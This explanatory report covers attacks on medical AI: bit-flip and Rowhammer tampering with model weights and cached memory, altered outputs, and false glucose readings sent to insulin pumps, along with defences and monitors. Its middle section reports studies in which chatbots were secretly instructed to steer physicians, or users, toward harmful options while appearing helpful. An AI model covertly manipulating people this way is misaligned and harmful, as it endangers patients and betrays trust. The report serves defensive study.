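Many models store each weight as a 16-bit floating-point number, which works like scientific notation in base 2. In one common format, the first bit gives the sign, the next five give the exponent and the last ten give the mantissa, which holds the digits. If s is the sign bit, E the number in the exponent bits and M the number in the mantissa bits, then for ordinary values:

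$$\text{weight} = (-1)^s \times 2^{E-15} \times \left(1 + \frac{M}{1024}\right)$$

A weight with s = 0, E = 8 and M = 512 has the value 2⁻⁷ × 1.5, or about 0.0117. The highest exponent bit is worth 16, so flipping it raises E from 8 to 24. The weight becomes 2⁹ × 1.5 = 768, which is 65,536 times as large. Flipping any other bit changes the weight much less.

| Flipped bit | New value of the weight |
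|---|---|
| None | 0.01172 |
| Sign | −0.01172 |
| Highest exponent bit | 768 |
| Highest mantissa bit | 0.00781 |
| Lowest mantissa bit | 0.01173 |

Suppose this weight belongs to a linear model like the one in the earlier example, where slight changes to all 10,000 pixels shifted the disease score by 2. With the weight at 768, a single mid-grey pixel (brightness 0.5) adds 384 to the score. The model would report disease with near certainty in almost every image where that pixel isn't black.

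Many language models use another 16-bit format, BF16, which has eight exponent bits. Flipping the highest exponent bit in the same weight multiplies it by 2¹²⁸, giving about 4 × 10³⁶. Some models store weights as 8-bit integers, which have no exponent and range from −128 to 127. *TFL* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2026) explains that attackers usually need more flips to damage these models.

### Flipping bits from a neighbour's program

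Memory chips store bits as small electric charges, arranged in rows. When a program accesses one row repeatedly and quickly, charge can leak from the row beside it, and a bit there may flip before the chip's regular refresh restores the charge. Researchers call this Rowhammer, and it lets a program change data it has no permission to touch.

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to do this on a separate graphics card with its own memory. On an NVIDIA A6000, they flipped eight bits across the four sections of memory they tested. They attacked five image-recognition networks, and a single flip in the highest exponent bit of a weight cut accuracy by 56 to 80 percentage points. Osborne (2026), in *AI's hidden attack surface*, reports that accuracy in one case fell from 80% to 0.1%. Networks of this type normally choose among 1,000 categories, so random guessing would also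 be right 0.1% of the time.

The attacker in this experiment needs only ordinary user privileges but must run a program on the same GPU as the victim. That can happen when a cloud company lets several customers take turns on one card. The researchers also assumed that the card's error correction was off, a setting cloud customers can choose. The attacker can't choose which memory cells are weak, so the attack works only if the victim's weights end up in those cells. A hospital that runs its model on its own card, with no outside users, is not exposed to this version of the attack. Lin and colleagues told NVIDIA about the problem in January 2025, and the company confirmed it.

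If a diagnostic model became no better than guessing, staff would soon notice and stop using it. So where a person reads the results, an attacker who wants to injure someone needs the model to appear to work normally. A closed-loop system that failed this badly could still do harm before anyone switched it off.

### From broken models to chosen falsehoods

Guo and colleagues looked for bit flips that would change a language model's answer to a chosen question without changing its other answers. Their program picks one bit at a time, favouring bits that push the model toward the false answer without doing much damage to its performance on unrelated text. In the paper's example, the altered model names William Henry Harrison as the first US president but still answers other questions correctly. The method worked on models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families with fewer than 50 flips.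 Earlier attacks often made language models produce obvious nonsense, sometimes after a single flip.

The questions came from tests of trivia, reading and arithmetic. A false answer about a drug would be the same kind of target, but the researchers did not try one. Their attacker must know all the model's weights and share a machine with it. Using Rowhammer would be especially difficult because the attacker would have to flip dozens of particular bits, whereas one flip in any of a great many weights may be enough to ruin a model. Someone with the access that Eclypsium assumed could write the new values directly into memory.

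Attackers can also target a model's working memory. When many conversations start with the same hidden instructions, a server can process those instructions once and keep the intermediate numbers for every conversation to reuse. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, simulated single bit flips in this shared store for Qwen3-8B, a small language model. They flipped the sign bit or the highest mantissa bit and avoided large exponent changes, which tend to make a model incoherent. The table gives the results for the mantissa bit, counting only answers that were correct before the flip.

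| Task | Correct answers that changed | Correct answers that became wrong | Share of changes that made the answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 13% | 0.29% | 2.3% |
| Trivia | 0.53% | 0.31% | 59% |
| Multiple-choice reasoning | 64% | 3.8% | 6.0% |

The programming answers often changed, but a changed program can still work because there are many ways to write one. A trivia question usually has one right answer, so most changes to the trivia answers were errors. The harm was almost entirely limited to questions that the model sometimes got wrong anyway, so the errors would look like ordinary mistakes to anyone reading the answers.

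This attacker can't choose which mistakes the model makes. Some of the damage is hard to separate from normal variation, since processing the requests in different groups made 1.5% of the multiple-choice answers wrong without any flip. But the model uses the damaged number in every conversation that starts with the same instructions, until the server discards that part of the store. In a popular health chatbot, even an increase of 0.3 percentage points could affect many people.

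In the experiment's one test of medical safety, the hidden instructions described a support assistant for a software company and told it to decline requests for medical advice. With 11 of the 30 mantissa flips, the model refused as required but then made a medical claim. In total, this happened in only 12 of 2,670 answers, all to the same two questions. One answer linked a stiff neck to the user's pillow, and another said that redness can be a sign of an infection that needs treatment. Neither claim is very dangerous, but a rule against medical advice can evidently fail even when nobody changes its wording.

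### Altering a correct answer

An attacker without access to a model's weights can still change its correct result on the way to a patient's record or a device. Suppose an AI system finds a collapsed lung on an X-ray and sends a message that would move the film to the top of the radiologist's list. Anyone who can alter that message can change "positive" to "negative", and can target a patient by name. The device that Mirsky and colleagues hid in a hospital network intercepted scans, but unencrypted results would be just as exposed.

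An attacker who controls the server can carry out either attack. Anthropic explains in a paper on confidential computing that running a model requires direct access to its weights and inputs and gives direct access to its outputs. Eclypsium has warned that a backdoor in the firmware of one NVIDIA server line could let an attacker control both the models on the machine and their results.

For an attacker with that much control, whether it is easier to alter the model or its output depends on the product. A diagnosis or a dose may be a single entry in a message, which ordinary software can replace. A chatbot's advice is harder to replace convincingly, because the attacker has to write a new explanation and keep it consistent when the patient asks more questions. If the attacker alters the model's weights instead, the model generates the explanation and the follow-up answers.

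Investigators would find an altered message easier to prove than altered weights. If someone had altered the message, the AI system's log would show a collapsed lung while the patient's record showed none. If someone had changed the weights, the log and the record would agree, so investigators would have to put the same question to a clean copy of the model and compare the medical conclusions, not the exact words. Even without tampering, regrouping the requests changed 11% of the programming answers in Yamamoto and Matsuura's experiment.

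### What each defence protects

| Defence | What it protects | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signed model file | The weights until the server loads them | Changes in memory |
| Error correction | Memory with one or two flipped bits in the same block | Some larger errors, and changes by software with permission to write |
| Memory isolation | The model from other customers and, in stronger forms, from the host machine | Malicious code inside the protected area |
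| Attestation | Confidence in what the machine was running when it made its report | Later changes |
| Signed result | The answer on its way to the record or device | Wrong answers from an altered model |

Error correction stores a few extra bits with each block of data, which let the memory repair one flipped bit and detect two. As Yamamoto and Matsuura note, three flips can go undetected. Valid patterns in such a code differ by at least four bits, so three flips can leave the data one bit away from a different valid pattern, and the memory then changes the data to that wrong pattern. Error correction on GPUs also reduces speed and capacity, and some cloud providers leave it off by default. Error correction doesn't protect against software with permission to write to the memory, because the memory computes new extra bits to match the false value.

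The simplest form of memory isolation is to give each customer a separate GPU, which prevents the attack in *GPUHammer* because the attacker must share a GPU with the victim. Confidential computing goes further by having the processor encrypt a customer's memory and stop even the host's operating system from reading or changing it. This would block the route that Eclypsium considers easiest. For years this protection covered only the main processor's memory, so the weights were exposed once they reached the GPU, but newer GPUs have their own protections. Confidential computing would not stop a malicious Python module that the customer installs, because the module would run inside the protected area.

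Attestation is proof of what a machine is running. The processor measures the software it has started and signs a report with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. A hospital could refuse to send patient data until the report matched a software version it had approved. This check would detect a server running the wrong software, but a report that is accurate when signed can be out of date a second later if an attacker changes the model's weights.

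Only a check that continues while the model runs can find such a change. The operator can regularly hash the weights in memory and compare the result with the hash of the signed file. Yamamoto and Matsuura recommend similar checks for stored working memory, rather than watching the model's answers for errors. The checking program has to run somewhere the attacker doesn't control, because a compromised operating system could hide the change by supplying the correct hash. An operator who can't arrange this can at least reload the model from its signed file every night. A single change would then cause at most one day of bad advice, unless the attacker still had access and made it again.

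## Whether doctors catch misleading AI advice

If an attack gets past the technical defences, a doctor may still notice that the AI's advice is wrong. Doctronic pointed to this safeguard when it told Axios that physicians review its prescriptions. In experiments, doctors catch some wrong advice, but they make far more mistakes when the advice is wrong than when it is good, and often more than they would make without AI advice.

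### A chatbot told to mislead

The most direct test so far is *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, published online 7 October 2026). The study recruited 225 physicians from 42 countries and eight disciplines, all working in neurocritical care, which is intensive care for patients with severe brain injuries or illnesses. Each physician made a series of diagnosis and treatment decisions on anonymised cases with an AI model's help.

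The physicians didn't know that the model had instructions to steer them toward the correct options in some cases and toward harmful ones in others. Expert consensus had established which options were correct and which were harmful.

| Result | Model steering toward correct options | Model steering toward harmful options |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
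| Physicians who made at least one harmful decision | 21 of 225 | 190 of 225 |

Of the 190 physicians who made a harmful decision with the misleading model, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. Only two physicians suspected systematic steering or manipulation.

More experienced physicians were not clearly safer, but some physicians seem to have been harder to mislead than others. The physicians made 2,485 decisions, an average of about 11 each, or five or six with each set of instructions if the two were equally common. If each decision with the misleading model had carried the same independent 49% risk of being harmful, only about six physicians would have made no harmful decisions, but 35 made none. Some of them may have had easier cases.

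The experiment compares physicians using a misleading model with physicians using a helpful one, rather than with physicians working without AI. Physicians working alone would probably have done worse than those with the helpful model, so the gap of 47 percentage points in harmful decisions likely overstates how much harm the misleading model does relative to using no AI.

The 49% figure covers the three middle steps in the chain from access to injury, starting with the wrong result and ending with the action taken on it. It doesn't measure how often an attacker could get control of a hospital's chatbot, or how often a harmful decision on paper would injure a real patient before someone corrected it.

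### Wrong advice without an attacker

Researchers had already measured automation bias with AI errors that were not meant as attacks. For the 2023 paper *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale that helps decide the patient's next steps. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting the ratings. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

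In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested 457 hospital clinicians on written cases of sudden breathing failure. The clinicians judged two cases without AI, three with an ordinary AI model and three with a systematically biased one. About half also saw an explanation of each AI prediction, based on the chest X-ray.

Language models give advice in sentences, which leaves more room for a convincing error. Qazi and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave doctors in Pakistan six written cases and let them consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*,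 describes one of these errors. The patient's symptoms and blood test pointed to myasthenia gravis, a treatable muscle weakness, but the AI suggested the fatal nerve disease ALS and cited a muscle test that the doctors had not been given.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) used real mistakes made by a commercial AI product. Ten British breast screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms alone, then again with the AI six weeks later.

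The table shows the results as percentages. The studies scored different things, so the figures are comparable only within a row. A dash means there is no figure.

| Experiment | Without AI | With good advice | With bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, average of 5 months' mammography experience | – | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Dratsch and colleagues, average of 13 months | – | 81.3 | 24.8 |
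| Dratsch and colleagues, average of 11 years | – | 82.3 | 45.5 |
| Jabbour and colleagues, no explanations | 73.0 | 75.9 | 61.7 |
| Jabbour and colleagues, with explanations | 73.0 | 77.4 | 63.9 |
| Qazi and colleagues | – | 84.9 | 73.3 |
| Taib and colleagues, cancers the AI missed | 71 | – | 39 |

The AI advice in the Pakistani trial contained planted errors in only half the cases. If the other half were unaffected, the average drop of 11.6 points means a drop of about 23 points on the cases with errors.

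Only two of these experiments show how doctors did without AI. Dratsch and colleagues acknowledged that their study lacked this comparison, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*. Their radiologists might have misjudged some of the 12 mammograms even without AI, but a drop from about 80% to 20% is too large for that to be the main explanation.

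In the American study, bad advice lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, while ordinary AI raised it by only 2.9. At those rates, clinicians would still do better on average with the AI as long as the bad model handled fewer than about one case in five. Larger benefits are possible. In a randomised study of 92 clinicians described in NEJM Clinician, those who could use GPT-4 did better on five complex cases than those with standard tools alone. A hospital therefore has good reason to keep using AI even if a rare attack would fool its doctors, but the average benefit does not protect a patient whose case an attacker has chosen.

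The British results also suggest that the AI's most dangerous error is missing a cancer, because readers often missed it too. But on healthy breasts that the AI had wrongly marked, readers were right 39% of the time with the AI and 21% without it. One possible reason is that the AI displayed marks with suspicion scores as low as 10 out of 100, and a low score may have reassured readers about something that had worried them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram with marks scored at 10% and 35%. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm on it without AI, but only two did with AI. An attacker who wanted to harm patients would therefore probably do better to suppress a warning than to add one, as with tumours removed from CT scans.

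### Why an attacker's errors may be harder to catch

A doctor who usually defers to a good AI system may be acting sensibly. Suppose the system is right in 95% of cases and the doctor in 80%, and that their errors are independent. The system alone is right in 0.95 × 0.20 = 19% of cases, and the doctor alone in 0.05 × 0.80 = 4%. So when only one of them is right, it is the system 83% of the time. An attacker can exploit this by changing a few answers and leaving the rest alone. The doctor's experience then still reflects how the system usually performs, but not how it performs on the altered cases. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the ten correct suggestions at the start may have built up trust in the same way. By the end, the least experienced radiologists rated the AI's accuracy at nine out of ten and their own skill at two.

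The attacker can also choose an error that looks reasonable. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study, led by the radiologist Filippo Pesapane, in which researchers shifted 30% of an AI's mammogram ratings by one category. Six breast radiologists followed the altered ratings about a third of the time.

A chatbot can give a plausible answer and then respond to doubts about it. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues with 233 people who were making everyday financial and emotional decisions. Some of them consulted an AI adviser that secretly aimed to promote a worse option. This multiplied the odds of preferring a worse option by roughly five to eight, yet between 76% and 87% of participants called the misleading advisers helpful. The result fits the low level of suspicion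 among the neurocritical care physicians, although these participants were not doctors judging medical evidence.

Deliberate errors could also be easier to catch than natural ones. An AI's natural mistakes tend to occur in difficult cases, where the doctor is also unsure. An attacker targeting a particular patient can't choose how difficult the case is, so the evidence against the false answer may be strong. A false rating that is only one category off may be hard to notice, but it may also make little difference to treatment. An attacker who wants to harm many patients has to repeat the error, so the hospital could find a pattern even if each doctor sees only one or two examples.

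None of these experiments compared deliberate and accidental errors on the same cases, and comparing results across studies doesn't settle the question. Correct decisions by the neurocritical care physicians fell by 58 percentage points when the chatbot steered them. But they fell about as much, by 57 and 60 points, for the two less experienced groups of radiologists in the study by Dratsch and colleagues, who saw fixed wrong suggestions without chatbot arguments to support them.

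The evidence on whether experience helps is also mixed. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that experienced primary care physicians resisted wrong AI advice much better than medical students did. One researcher suggested that experts check an explanation against what they know, while novices may treat the explanation as evidence. Consistent with this, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, found that misleading explanations reduced the accuracy of 111 medical students, while correct ones did not significantly improve it. Experience may help doctors resist a fixed wrong answer but help much less against a chatbot that keeps steering the conversation.

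### Judging the case first

Having doctors form their own opinion before they see the AI's seems to have helped very little in Pesapane's study. Radiologists who saw the altered rating before deciding followed it in 36.1% of cases. When it appeared after they had made an initial reading, they changed a correct answer to the wrong one in 33.9%.

A doctor's first opinion may be more useful if the doctor has to write it down before consulting the AI. A colleague could then see that the diagnosis changed afterward and ask why. Pesapane's team suggests recording these first impressions but did not test whether doing so prevents errors.

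Heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the AI, had a larger effect in that study, and the two rates fell to 17.8% and 17.2%. The readers saw the heatmaps only in the last of three rounds with the same mammograms, so practice may account for part of the improvement. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, explanations recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 percentage points lost to the biased model, a gain small enough to be due to chance.

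The source of the error may explain the difference. Pesapane's team changed the rating after the AI produced it, so the heatmap presumably still reflected the AI's original analysis and could conflict with the false rating. In the American study, the model itself was biased. If the same holds for attacks, a heatmap could help expose an altered output but would be less useful against an altered model. An attacker who controlled the whole system could change the heatmap too.

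### Warnings and training

All 44 doctors in the Pakistani trial had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate an AI's answers, and the planted errors still lowered their scores. Because everyone took the course, we can't tell from the trial how much worse they would have done without it. A warning before the task might help more, but it did little for the radiologists looking for cancers that had been digitally removed from CT scans. A warning could also make doctors reject good advice.

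According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), Dratsch suggested showing doctors how confident the AI is in each answer, teaching them how it reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. His experiment tested none of these measures. Confidence scores would be a weak defence against an attack, because adding a false word to the mole photographs left the models' stated confidence about the same or raised it.

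Accountability could even harm patients if the law punishes doctors for overruling an AI. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports research finding that such doctors could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. A doctor who vaguely suspects tampering but has no proof would then have a reason to follow the AI's advice.

### A second reader or a second model

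A second doctor is most useful if they haven't seen the AI's answer. When the British readers used the AI, they missed about 61% of the cancers it had failed to mark, compared with 29% when they read alone. If readers' errors were independent and either reader could call a patient back, two readers using the AI would both miss 37% of those cancers, while one using the AI and one working alone would both miss 18%. Real errors are not independent, because some cancers are hard for everyone to see, so both figures are probably too low. None of the experiments described here paired a reader using AI with one working alone, and an unaided second reader would take up some of the time that AI is supposed to save.

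A second AI model could do the same job more cheaply by flagging cases where it disagrees with the first. It would need to come from a different supplier, or one attack might alter both. It would also need to read the original records and not the doctor's conclusion, because a doctor's view influences language models' answers too. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) compared 21 models with and without a clinician's view of the case. A misleading view made all 21 less likely to include the correct diagnosis in their top three. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) found that a fabricated but plausible clinician's opinion could make models abandon a correct decision. If a misled doctor wrote the false diagnosis into the notes, a second model that read those notes might agree with it.

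Even an independent second model can't detect a forged scan or blood test if both models receive it. When the models disagree, a doctor still has to decide which one to believe. These studies tested how easily someone can sway a model, but they didn't test whether alerting doctors when models disagree helps them resist an attack.

### From test cases to a ward

Doctors on a ward can catch errors in ways that written cases don't allow. They can examine the patient again, order another test or ask a colleague, and they have reason to reconsider if the patient gets worse after treatment. These checks are most useful when the harm is slow and reversible. A wrong decision about a patient whose brain is swelling may do lasting damage before anyone can reconsider it.

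Other differences suggest that doctors would catch less wrong advice in practice than in the experiments. In the altered parts of the mammography and Pakistani trials, between 30% and 50% of the AI's answers were wrong, so the doctors had many chances to become suspicious. Wrong answers should be much rarer in a hospital, so doctors there would have less reason to check each answer. They would also be busier and more tired, although knowing that a real patient could be hurt might make them more careful. Pesapane's team regards its results as evidence that wrong advice sways radiologists and that design can reduce the effect, not as an estimate of how often radiologists are swayed in screening.

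*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* describes a more realistic test. Doctors entered a simulated intensive care unit, examined a mannequin and reviewed the data for six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An experimenter playing the bedside nurse then asked them to prescribe fluids and a drug to raise blood pressure for the next hour. An AI gave them recommendations, some of which were unsafe. A hospital could run a similar exercise with its own staff and software, planting a few false recommendations and counting how many end up in prescriptions.

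## False glucose readings and automated insulin dosing

An automated insulin pump can act on a false glucose reading while its user is asleep, with no doctor or nurse to check the dose. About 8.4 million people worldwide have type 1 diabetes, in which the body stops producing insulin, the hormone that moves glucose from the blood into the tissues. An automated insulin delivery system, also called an artificial pancreas, measures the user's glucose and supplies insulin day and night.

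*Detection of Deployment Operational Deviations for Safety and Security* (2026) describes the three parts of an automated insulin dosing system. A sensor measures glucose just under the skin, an algorithm calculates how much insulin the person needs, and a pump delivers it. The insulin changes the person's glucose, the sensor sends a new reading about five minutes later, and the cycle repeats. Users often still request the larger doses that cover meals, but the system adjusts insulin between meals without needing their approval.

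Too much insulin is a more urgent error than too little because it can kill within hours, while too little takes days to kill (Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues, 2024, *GlucOS*). Injected insulin can take up to six hours to absorb fully, and nobody can remove it from the body.

### Fixed rules and learned models

Most of these systems contain less AI than the name "artificial pancreas" suggests. In 2024, Venugopalan and colleagues wrote that none of them used a deep neural network, because developers could not explain such a network's decisions and a single bad prediction could be fatal. The systems used older methods instead. Medtronic's MiniMed 780G builds on PID control, which sets the dose from how far glucose is from its target, how long it has been off and how fast it is changing. Insulet's Omnipod 5 builds on model predictive control, which uses equations describing the body to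 forecast glucose and choose a dose.

Neural networks are more common in products that advise a person. *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2024) identified them in d-Nav, which predicts insulin doses, and in One Drop's glucose monitoring system. Researchers are also trying to have learned models control the pump. *DiabAgent* (2026) tested AI agents on simulated patients, including an adolescent girl whose sensor drifted while some of her insulin leaked away. The agent saw only the measurements and the device's records, so it could not directly check for either problem.

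An attacker who falsifies a glucose reading can cause a wrong insulin dose even if the system uses a fixed rule instead of a neural network. The rule will correctly calculate a dose for the false reading, but that dose will be wrong for the patient.

### From a false reading to an overdose

People who inject insulin by hand use a simple formula to bring high glucose down, and automated systems do a more elaborate version of the same calculation:

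$$\text{dose} = \frac{\text{reported glucose} - \text{target}}{\text{correction factor}}$$

A correction dose of insulin is the glucose reading minus the target, divided by the correction factor, which is how far one unit of insulin lowers the person's glucose. Suppose the target is 100 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), the factor is 50 and the true glucose is 120. The right dose is 20 ÷ 50 = 0.4 units. If an attacker changes the reading to 300, the formula gives 200 ÷ 50 = 4 units, ten times the right dose.

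Four units of insulin would lower this person's glucose by about 200 mg/dL, and their glucose is only 120 mg/dL. The body would release some stored glucose, but without sugar the person could develop severe hypoglycaemia. Hypoglycaemia is glucose below about 70 mg/dL, and severe cases can cause seizures, unconsciousness and death.

A second false reading would make matters worse if the system simply repeated the calculation. Automated systems therefore track the insulin still active in the body, called insulin on board, and subtract it from the next dose. They can also limit the size of a dose. The table shows what these safeguards do if the sensor reports 300 four times in a row over 15 minutes and none of the insulin has worn off.

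| Safeguard | Units after one false reading | Units after four |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 16 |
| Subtracting insulin on board | 4 | 4 |
| Limit of 1 unit per dose | 1 | 4 |
| Both of these | 1 | 4 |
| Limit of 1 unit on total insulin on board | 1 | 1 |

A limit on each dose only delays the overdose by 15 minutes, because the system delivers the rest after the next readings. Limiting the total insulin works better. With a limit of one unit, this person's glucose would fall from 120 to about 70, the edge of hypoglycaemia, instead of far below it.

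### Deceiving a glucose predictor

Elnawawy and colleagues tested how false readings affect a learned model. They wanted to study a commercial app, DreaMed Advisor Pro, but its method is secret, so they used a published neural network that predicts glucose 30 or 60 minutes ahead. They used eight weeks of recorded measurements from each of six people with type 1 diabetes. In their scenario, an attacker intercepts the Bluetooth signal between the sensor and phone and can change the sensor readings but only read the other data, such as meals and insulin doses.

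The attack program replaced normal or low readings with high ones, up to 499 mg/dL. It succeeded if the network then predicted high glucose (above 125 mg/dL for someone who hadn't eaten, or above 180 mg/dL after a meal). Success varied widely between patients.

| True glucose | Success rate, fasting | Success rate, after a meal |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 67.4% to 100% | 44.2% to 97.9% |
| Low | 72.4% to 100% | 28.0% to 100% |

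The second row matters more because a person whose glucose is already low may need sugar and could get insulin instead. The figures are rates of wrong predictions. The researchers did not calculate the resulting doses, simulate their effect on a patient, or break into a real sensor. They reported that nobody had documented a real attack on such a system.

Every false reading was above the threshold for high glucose, so a rule that relied only on the latest reading would have been wrong every time. The neural network also used earlier data, and the false readings didn't always fool it. The results therefore don't show that learned models are easier to fool than fixed rules. Learned models would have a special weakness if tiny changes to the readings could cause large errors, as they can with images, but this experiment allowed large changes, so it doesn't show that.

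### Tampering with a simulated patient

Other researchers have used computer models of patients to study how the error affects the body. In *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems*, Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues (2021) connected ten simulated adults to OpenAPS, free software that some people use to run their own insulin pumps. They connected ten patients in another simulator to a second control program. Each run covered about 12 hours, as if the person had eaten dinner and gone to bed.

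In each run, the researchers temporarily changed a value inside the control program, such as the glucose level or the insulin rate. In language-model terms, this is closer to tampering with working memory than to faking a sensor signal. Of the 8,820 runs with each program, 33.9% reached a dangerous state with OpenAPS and 39.3% with the other program. A state counted as dangerous if the risk from low or high glucose was high and rising on a standard index.

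For individual OpenAPS patients, the rate ranged from 6.7% to 92.4%, so the average is a poor guide to any one person. In 13.8% of the dangerous cases, glucose fell below 40 mg/dL, a level at which people can't function. Setting the glucose value or the insulin rate to its maximum did the most damage, because the extra insulin kept working after the tampering stopped. Danger followed the change by about three hours on average, which leaves time for a safeguard to act, though a sleeping patient might not respond.

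In 7.1% of the dangerous runs, the patient was in danger before the researchers tampered with anything. Leaving these runs out lowers the OpenAPS figure from 33.9% to about 31.5%. The simulated patients also never ate, so nobody treated low glucose with juice, as a person woken by an alarm might.

*KnowSafe* (Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues, 2023) found similar results in a larger set of 17,640 simulations, of which 6,545 (37%) became hazardous when the system had no added protection. Its definition of hazardous was much looser, however. It counted any glucose value below 70 or above 180, and many people with diabetes go above 180 after an ordinary meal.

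### Radio attacks and ordinary faults

An attacker who can command the pump directly does not need to feed the algorithm false glucose readings. *Securing Automated Insulin Delivery Systems*, a 2025 review, cites early experiments showing that an attacker could deliver a lethal dose over an unencrypted radio link from at least 20 metres away. In June 2019 Medtronic recalled its MiniMed 508 pump and several Paradigm models because of a weakness of this kind. In *Certain Medtronic MiniMed Insulin Pumps Have Potential Cybersecurity Risks* (2019), the FDA told patients to switch to better-protected models. The American Hospital Association (2019) put the number of affected US patients at about 4,000.

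Someone nearby could have connected to one of these pumps, changed its settings and controlled its insulin delivery. Such an attack would not have involved AI, and a perfect glucose sensor would not have prevented it. Medtronic later recalled more than 31,000 remote controllers because of another radio weakness, and SecurityWeek reports that neither the company nor the FDA knew of any harm to patients.

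Recalls in 2025 and 2026 show that dosing software can give the wrong dose even without an attacker. In February 2025 Tandem Diabetes Care began correcting a defect in pumps that used its Control-IQ+ software. According to the FDA, the software could miscalculate the glucose trend if the sensor lost its connection and glucose was above 255 mg/dL when the gap began or ended. The pump could then deliver too much or too little insulin. RegDataLab (2025), which republishes recall records, lists this recall as Class I, the most serious kind, but for one of the two pump models it lists only 63 units.

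Another Tandem defect could trigger an unexpected automatic dose when the pump was paired with Dexcom's G7 sensor. RegDataLab lists 122,958 units in the Class II recall, which began in August 2025. Both defects could cause an unneeded dose that no person had approved, which is what an attacker would want from a false reading.

Mechanical faults can do similar damage. In February 2026, Medtronic began recalling pumps that could deliver too much insulin when raised above the place where it enters the body, and too little when lowered below it, according to AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-1751-2026*. In March, Insulet recalled some Omnipod 5 devices because a tear could let insulin leak. None of these four cases had an attack as its stated cause, so a hospital or family investigating an overdose should consider a defect before an attack.

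### Checking the reading

The most direct defence is for the sensor to sign its readings, as a scanner can sign its images, so that the pump can reject forged ones. The signature should also cover the time or a running count, or an attacker could record a genuine high reading and resend it later. This would stop the Bluetooth attack that Elnawawy and colleagues describe, but not an attacker who controlled the device at either end.

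Plausibility checks can catch some false readings that carry a valid signature. A jump from 120 to 300 mg/dL in five minutes is a rise of 36 mg/dL a minute, far faster than glucose normally changes. But if a system rejects only rises faster than 3 mg/dL a minute, an attacker can raise the readings from 120 to 300 over an hour without any being rejected.

A better check compares each reading with a forecast based on earlier readings and the insulin already given. If insulin should be lowering glucose and the sensor reports a steady rise, something is wrong. For their tests on sensor attacks, Zhou and colleagues added up the differences between readings and forecasts, after subtracting a small allowance b for normal error:

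$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + |\text{reading}_t - \text{forecast}_t| - b)$$

The system raises an alarm when S passes a set limit. With an allowance of 5 and a limit of 30, readings 15 mg/dL above the forecast add 10 to S each time and trigger the alarm at the fourth reading, while readings that stay 4 mg/dL above the forecast never trigger it. In the *KnowSafe* simulations, large falsifications were detected within a few readings, and small ones did not change the dose enough to endanger the patient.

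Meals make such checks harder, because a meal that the user hasn't entered also causes an unexpected rise in glucose. *Detection of Bias Injection Attacks on the Glucose Sensor* (Tosun, Teixeira and colleagues, 2022) presents a forecast-based detector for this situation. GlucOS's designers also consider an attacker who serves someone a meal with a calculated amount of carbohydrate, so that genuine readings mislead a learned model.

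Learned detectors can look for subtler patterns, but people's glucose varies so much that normal data from one patient may resemble an attack on another. *Learning from the Good Ones* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) trained detectors only on recorded data from the patients who were hardest to attack, which increased the share of attacks caught by up to 27.5%. *ROAST* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that also used hospital data, found an average gain of 16.2% when the attacker had no inside knowledge of the prediction model, but only 3.93% when the attacker did. In both cases the attacker didn't know about the detector or try to evade it, though a determined attacker probably would try.

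### Checking the dose

A safety monitor can also check the pump's commands, regardless of what caused them. Zhou and colleagues built one for their 2021 study that blocks commands that make no sense in context, such as raising the insulin rate when glucose is low and falling and plenty of insulin is already active. It prevented 54% of the dangerous outcomes, but its false alarms caused eight new ones. *KnowSafe*, which forecasts danger and plans a way back to normal glucose, prevented 92.8%, and no simulated patient's glucose fell below 54 mg/dL.

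In these tests, both monitors still received true sensor readings because the tampering affected the control program. If the sensor readings are false, a monitor that relies on them may fail to stop an overdose. *KnowSafe* also tested attacks on the sensor. Because the system detected the attack first, it could rebuild its estimate from older, trusted data, and it still prevented 88.7% of the hazards. A second source of information, such as a finger-prick blood test, makes a monitor more independent of the sensor.

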